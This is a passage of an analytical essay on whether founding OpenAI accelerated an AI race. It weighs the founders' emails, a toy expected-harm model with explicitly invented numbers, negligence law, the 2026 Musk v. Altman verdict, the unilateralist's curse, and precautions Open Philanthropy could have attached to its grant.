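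In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they too were concerned that Hassabis could create one. But they raised this to object to Musk's own negotiation for initial control of a planned for-profit company. They told him it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose. Altman made a similar point at the trial in 2026. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions.

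Less than two years after the launch, two of the founders saw that their own lab posed the danger they had founded it to prevent. A second lab makes a dictatorship less likely only if nobody can take over that lab.

The emails also contain little evidence against Hassabis. One reader of the compilation asked why the founders feared him in particular and not just Google. Another noted that he was a champion at Diplomacy, a board game in which players win by betraying their allies at the right moment, but that is a weak reason to found a laboratory.

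### Could they have left DeepMind its lead?

Hoffman thought DeepMind would have been safer without a strong rival, because it could have stopped to check its work. For this to work, Hassabis would have needed to be independent enough to pause work that Google wanted, and restrained enough for the world to trust him with the result. Google had already bought DeepMind by the time Altman wrote to Musk.

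Sutskever's estimates from July 2017 cast doubt on DeepMind's independence. He thought Google Brain, Google's other AI group, had about 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. DeepMind had rented 5,000 of them for AlphaGo, and he had apparently heard that heavy use at Brain reduced DeepMind's quotas. These figures come from a competitor, but they suggest that DeepMind relied on Google for computing power and shared it with colleagues who had their own plans. If Google had wanted to hurry, Hassabis could have objected but could not easily have refused.

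OpenAI had 600 GPUs at the time. In December 2018 Musk put its chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google at 0 percent unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He wrote that humanity's future was in the hands of a person whose name OpenAI blacked out; Internal Tech Emails identifies him as Hassabis. If Musk was right, OpenAI had so far done little good as a counterweight and little harm as a competitor. The founders could not have created a counterweight without risking that harm, because any lab strong enough to keep DeepMind from dominating AI was also strong enough to race it.

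OpenAI's founders had options besides founding a lab or doing nothing. Altman could have sent his letter about regulation first. Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, could have campaigned for Google to give DeepMind a legal right to pause. The founders did not weigh these options in the published emails, although they may have discussed them in person. The options were unlikely to succeed, but they would not have created another competitor.

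### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a race adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster. A new lab has a 50 percent chance of improving safety across the field, which would lower the chance of disaster by 4 points. On average, then, the lab's safety work lowers it by 2 points.

A race would come anyway with probability *r*. If it would not, the new lab starts one with probability *p*. The expected harm is therefore 10 × (1 − *r*) × *p* points, which outweighs the 2-point benefit when *p* is greater than 0.2/(1 − *r*).

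| Chance that a race comes anyway (*r*) | The founders should refuse if the lab's chance of starting one (*p*) is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 25% | 27% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 75% | 80% |
| 90% | No value is high enough |

Two people can therefore agree completely about the lab and still disagree about whether to found it. If both put *p* at 50 percent, someone who thinks a race has a 25 percent chance of happening anyway expects 3.75 points of harm and decides against founding the lab, while someone who puts that chance at 75 percent expects 1.25 points and goes ahead.

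This is a problem for anyone who cites Alexander's 2015 essay as an argument against founding OpenAI. He thought competition was already heating up, which implies a high *r* and therefore a weak case for refusing. Hoffman had a better reason to want OpenAI not to exist, because he believed DeepMind had a comfortable lead.

Founding the lab could do harm even if a race would have happened anyway, because a new competitor can make the race worse or bring it forward, leaving less time for alignment research. Suppose this adds 3 points of harm whenever a race was coming anyway. At *r* = 90 percent, the added harm is 2.7 points on average. That is more than the lab's whole benefit, so the founders should refuse even if the lab could never start a race by itself.

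The answer also depends on how long the lab stays careful. If safety-minded labs tend to turn into ordinary companies, as Alexander came to believe, the chance of improving safety might be 25 percent instead of 50, and every threshold in the table would be half as high. The thresholds would be higher if the founders were right to fear a single winner. If a race prevents 5 points of harm by keeping one person or company from controlling AI, its net harm is only 5 points and the thresholds double. At *r* = 50 percent, the founders should then refuse only if *p* is above 80 percent.

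The 2017 grant needs a separate calculation, because OpenAI already existed. Suppose the grant raised the chance of OpenAI starting a race by 2 points, and a board seat had a 5 percent chance of securing the 4-point safety improvement. At *r* = 50 percent, the harm is 0.1 points and the benefit is 0.2. So an objection strong enough to rule out founding a lab may not rule out a grant to it. If the grant's endorsement drew in many other people and raised the chance of a race by 5 points, the harm would be 0.25 points, which exceeds the benefit.

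Nobody in 2015 or 2017 could have defended any of these numbers to within a factor of two. But a funder could still have roughly estimated *r* and *p* and seen which one the decision depended on.

### How a court would judge the risk

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* builds foreseeability into Judge Hand's formula, the test for negligence in the Duluth experiment. *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* (Zipursky, 2009) says a jury should weigh the burden of a precaution against the likelihood and severity of harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen.

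A defendant can be negligent without having foreseen the danger, if a reasonable person would have foreseen it. Reasonable care can also include finding out how likely an accident is. By this standard, Open Philanthropy could not excuse itself by saying that nobody had sent it an objection about a race, especially when it was already funding the institute that had published the race model. But it would still have a defence if the burden of avoiding the risk would have outweighed the risk.

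The law also limits liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct negligent. In Zipursky's example, a father hands his child a loaded gun, and she drops it on someone's foot. He was negligent because she might have fired it, but he is not liable for the foot injury, since an unloaded gun would have hurt just as much. The objection to openness has a similar problem. The feared harm was that strangers would misuse what OpenAI shared, but people now mostly complain about a commercial race between companies that keep their best models closed.

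The comparison with negligence has several flaws, one of which is that courts traditionally ignore the harm a precaution does to third parties. Perry (2024) describes a bus that could slow down at a cost of $50 and spare pedestrians $500 worth of risk, so a driver who does not slow down is negligent. But if the passengers are doctors on their way to a hospital, the delay also harms their patients by $480, and slowing down is worse overall. OpenAI's founders are in this driver's position. Their main defence is that refusing to start the lab would have deprived the rest of the world of a chance of safer AI, and the traditional test leaves out that kind of harm.

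Hand's formula is also of little use when the possible loss is human extinction. Almost any probability multiplied by such a loss is greater than the burden of not founding a company, so founding any AI lab would count as negligent. A person who could have made DeepMind safer by competing with it would be equally negligent for choosing not to. When both choices might end in catastrophe, the only useful question is which makes it less likely.

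Finally, a court would want proof that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Nobody can prove that the AI race would not have happened without OpenAI. If it would have happened anyway, the founders might not be liable, but they could still deserve blame for taking a reckless gamble, even though it made no difference.

### What Musk v. Altman did not decide

A court spent three weeks on OpenAI's history in the spring of 2026, but it ruled only on whether Musk had sued in time. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves when they turned the lab into a business. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that he had sued too late. AP reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims.

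The time limit for Musk's claims was three years, and the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original non-profit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jurors answered only the questions about timing on their verdict form (The Decoder, 2026, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*). Musk said he would appeal. Earlier, the judge had called some of the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but thought it a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust had ever existed (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*).

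So the verdict does not show whether OpenAI stayed true to its founding mission. Even a win for Musk would have shown little about the race, because OpenAI could have remained a non-profit, kept every promise to its donors and still frightened Google into moving faster.

### The most hopeful person decides

Even if most of the well-meaning people who could each start an AI lab think it would do harm, the lab will appear if one of them disagrees. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Their opening historical cases include Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but had not. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

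In their model, an action has a true value, and each person estimates it with a random error. Everybody wants what is best for the world and acts if their own estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the typical error (the standard deviation) is 1, one person has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking the action is good. The chance that at least one person does is about 50 percent with four people and 82 percent with ten. The risk rises even though nobody is selfish or biased, because the person who overestimates the value most determines whether the action is taken.

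A person who understands this should require more than a favourable estimate before acting. If actions are as likely to be good as bad, and their values vary about as much as people's errors in estimating them, the best rule for two people is for each to act only if their own estimate is above 0.54. For four people, the threshold is 1. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest pooling information or deferring to a majority vote. A person who cannot hold a vote can try to imagine how one would go. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA until a conference the next February could agree on safety guidelines.

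The argument was available to OpenAI's founders. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) had set it out as a working paper two years before the launch. A commenter on the email compilation says that Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and met him in 2015.

If OpenAI's founders had imagined a vote, though, they might well have won it. The unilateralist's curse applies when one person acts against the judgement of the others, and in December 2015 most of the others, including MIRI, seemed to approve. Some had private doubts, which the founders could have discovered only by asking. Hassabis told Musk about his within a month, but he was a competitor, which made it awkward to defer to him.

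The curse also weakens the critics' alternative, which was to leave DeepMind its lead. That would have worked only if everyone with the money and talent to found a rival had held back. If ten people could have founded one and each had a 16 percent chance of doing so, a rival would probably have appeared without Musk and Altman. This raises *r* in the decision example. But each of the ten can use the same reasoning as an excuse to go ahead, and if they all do, a rival is certain.

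Two of the model's assumptions fit AI labs poorly. The first is that the value of an action does not depend on who takes it, but Christiano defended OpenAI on the grounds that a well-intentioned lab differs from a careless one. The second is that everybody acts for the common good. Musk did not want to be "whipped" by DeepMind, and Sutskever and Brockman admitted in 2017 that the prospect of financial return had influenced their decisions. Self-interest gives people another reason to start labs, so the real bias may be larger than in the model.

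*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people who defied the majority, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, have often done great good. It says that people who want to prevent an action should argue from specific harms rather than from a general rule of deference. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle, although they suspect that people remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed. The post's advice is sound for this case. Hoffman could point to a specific harm, and the curse implies only that a founder who disagreed with him should also have wondered why.

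### Precautions short of refusing

A decision-maker who took the race objection seriously could have looked for precautions that would make the lab worth founding. Suppose *r* and *p* are both 50 percent in the invented example. The lab then does 2.5 points of harm for 2 points of benefit, and nobody should found it. If some precaution lowers *p* to 30 percent without reducing the benefit, the harm falls to 1.5 points and the lab is worth founding.

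As precautions, Open Philanthropy (2017) obtained the board seat, published its reasons for the grant, and planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years. But the grant was for general support. An obvious alternative was to fund only safety research, which OpenAI had first asked about. This would have had a limited effect, since a lab that receives money for safety can spend more of its other money on something else, but it would have made clear what the funder was endorsing.

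It could also have made each year's $10 million depend on OpenAI's conduct. Karnofsky may have considered something like this a few months later. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, passed on word from Altman that Karnofsky was "irked" by plans for a for-profit company and had potentially offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Altman mentioned $100 million. This account is second-hand, and Zilis noted that Karnofsky had not firmly committed.

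Such a condition might have done more to delay the change than to prevent it, because a donor offering $100 million has little hold over an organization that expects to need billions. In March 2019, while Karnofsky was on its board, OpenAI wrote in a draft announcement of its for-profit company that it would need many billions of dollars and had not been able to raise that much as a non-profit. The company's first investors could earn up to 100 times their money.

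A written condition would at least have made it clear whether OpenAI later broke it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's lawyers argued at trial that Musk's donations had come without conditions. A short agreement in 2015 listing the changes that required a donor's consent would have taken little effort and might have prevented much of the dispute.

The timing of Open Philanthropy's main review was also a weakness, because it was due around the spring of 2020, a year after OpenAI created its for-profit company. An informal review could have dealt with the change, but it would have been safer to agree beforehand on events that would bring the full review forward, such as a new legal structure, a first commercial product or an investment above a certain size. Open Philanthropy could also have used the review to examine whether DeepMind had sped up in response to OpenAI.

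Publishing its doubts would have required even less of Open Philanthropy. Hoffman thought OpenAI mainly wanted the grant for Open Philanthropy's approval. The funder could have qualified that approval with a paragraph on the grant page giving a rough chance that OpenAI would make a race worse and naming the evidence that would lead the funder to withdraw. OpenAI might have disliked the paragraph enough to decline the money, but then the funder would have learned, before paying anything, how OpenAI responded to criticism.

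The founders eventually took an easy precaution of their own. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that they were not willing to destroy the world in a close race. That April Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter, which included a promise to stand aside for a safety-conscious rival close to AGI. The draft suggested that a typical trigger would be the rival having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

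OpenAI could have made this promise at its launch, when it might have reassured DeepMind that the new lab did not intend to race to the end. But the promise covered only a "value-aligned" project, and OpenAI would judge which projects qualified. DeepMind was the most likely to finish first, and seven months before the draft, Sutskever and Brockman had written that they feared DeepMind's leader might become a dictator.
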